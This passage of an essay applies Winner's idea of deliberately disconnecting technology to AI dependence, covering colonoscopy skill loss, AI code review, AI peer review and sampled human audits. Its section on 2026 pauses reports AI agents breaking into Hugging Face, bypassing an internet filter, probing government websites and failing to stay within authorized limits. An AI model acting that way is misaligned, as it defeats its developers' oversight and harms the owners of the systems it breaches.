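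The Polish doctors accidentally ran something like Winner's experiment. If their centers had used AI in every colonoscopy, nobody would have noticed that unassisted detection had fallen. A software company could deliberately run a similar test by switching off AI review in one team for a month. The company depends on AI for speed if the team merely falls behind, but for judgment if the reviewers no longer understand the code well enough to approve it. In the second case, the company would need far more than a month to recover.

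### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), its largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28. Six days later, the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

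On September 20 an OpenAI agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), the company then announced a pause in all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026) instead links the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

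The September incident suggests that OpenAI's precautions after the August pause were not enough to contain its agents. Later that month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits.

Winner wanted people to learn what they have come to depend on and whether they want to depend on it. The August pauses mainly affected work on future models, so people who already used ChatGPT or Claude didn't have to give anything up. The companies were also trying to restart safely and were not considering whether to restart at all. The September pause came closer to Winner's idea because it included tool use. If it left OpenAI's own researchers without their best agents, they could have recorded which tasks took longer,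 which they could no longer do, and which nobody missed.

### Can institutions afford to disconnect?

Switching off useful software can hurt people. In a Danish trial with 795 patients, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, doctors found adenomas in 59.1 percent of patients when they used AI and 46.6 percent when they didn't. Suppose a clinic gained those 12.5 points whenever it used AI and lost the 6 points seen in Poland whenever it didn't. It would find adenomas in more patients than if it had never adopted AI, as long as it used AI in more than about a third of its colonoscopies. This is only a rough guide because the two figures come from different countries, but it suggests that a loss of skill may be worth accepting.

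Winner rules out any experiment that would endanger someone's life or safety (p. 331). A clinic could respect this by having doctors examine some patients first without AI and then again with it. Doctors would catch some of what they missed the first time, and the clinic would learn how well they see without AI, though the procedure would take longer.

Competition is another reason not to disconnect. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Yet in August it paused some of its training, so it must have thought a limited pause would not set it back too far. Winner's experiments can be smaller still. If one of a company's twenty equal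 teams works without AI for a month and produces half as much as usual, the company loses 2.5 percent of that month's output.

A more basic problem for Winner's method is that a short trial cannot reveal slow effects. A month without snowmobiles would not have made the reindeer tame again. A study by He and colleagues found that developers needed about nine months with AI to double their output, so they might also need many months without it to recover old skills. A short trial can also exaggerate dependence, because people need time to find substitutes for the tool. Repeating the trial every year would help with both problems. If the same team finds its month without AI harder each time, its dependence is growing.

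### Using AI to examine decisions

AI can also help people examine decisions if it adds to their own review. The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence tried AI-written reviews of papers alongside human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey in which 53.9 percent of respondents found the AI reviews useful, but about half thought the reviews missed points that a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8 percent said an AI review had changed their view of a paper. The rest may have had good reasons to keep their own judgment, or they may have ignored sound criticism.

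Anyone who ignored the AI reviews probably missed some sound criticism. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Of the points that only AI reviewers raised, 81.8 percent were correct. But three AI reviewers together matched only about half of the specific criticisms that people made, and AI reviewers repeated one another far more than people did. An editor with two AI reviews would therefore probably learn more from a human review than from a third AI review.

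People can also check an AI system's work without reading all of it. Suppose the system approves thousands of changes a month and people carefully examine a random 300 of them. If they find no serious faults, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of the changes contain one. The sample size they need depends on how precise an answer they want and hardly at all on the total number of changes, so this kind of review can keep up with faster output.

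However, a sample will usually miss rare disastrous changes. If one change in 10,000 is disastrous, a random sample of 300 has only a 3 percent chance of including it, so people would still have to review the most dangerous kinds of change individually. They also need to be able to recognize faults, and examining the sample before reading any AI review would give them regular practice.
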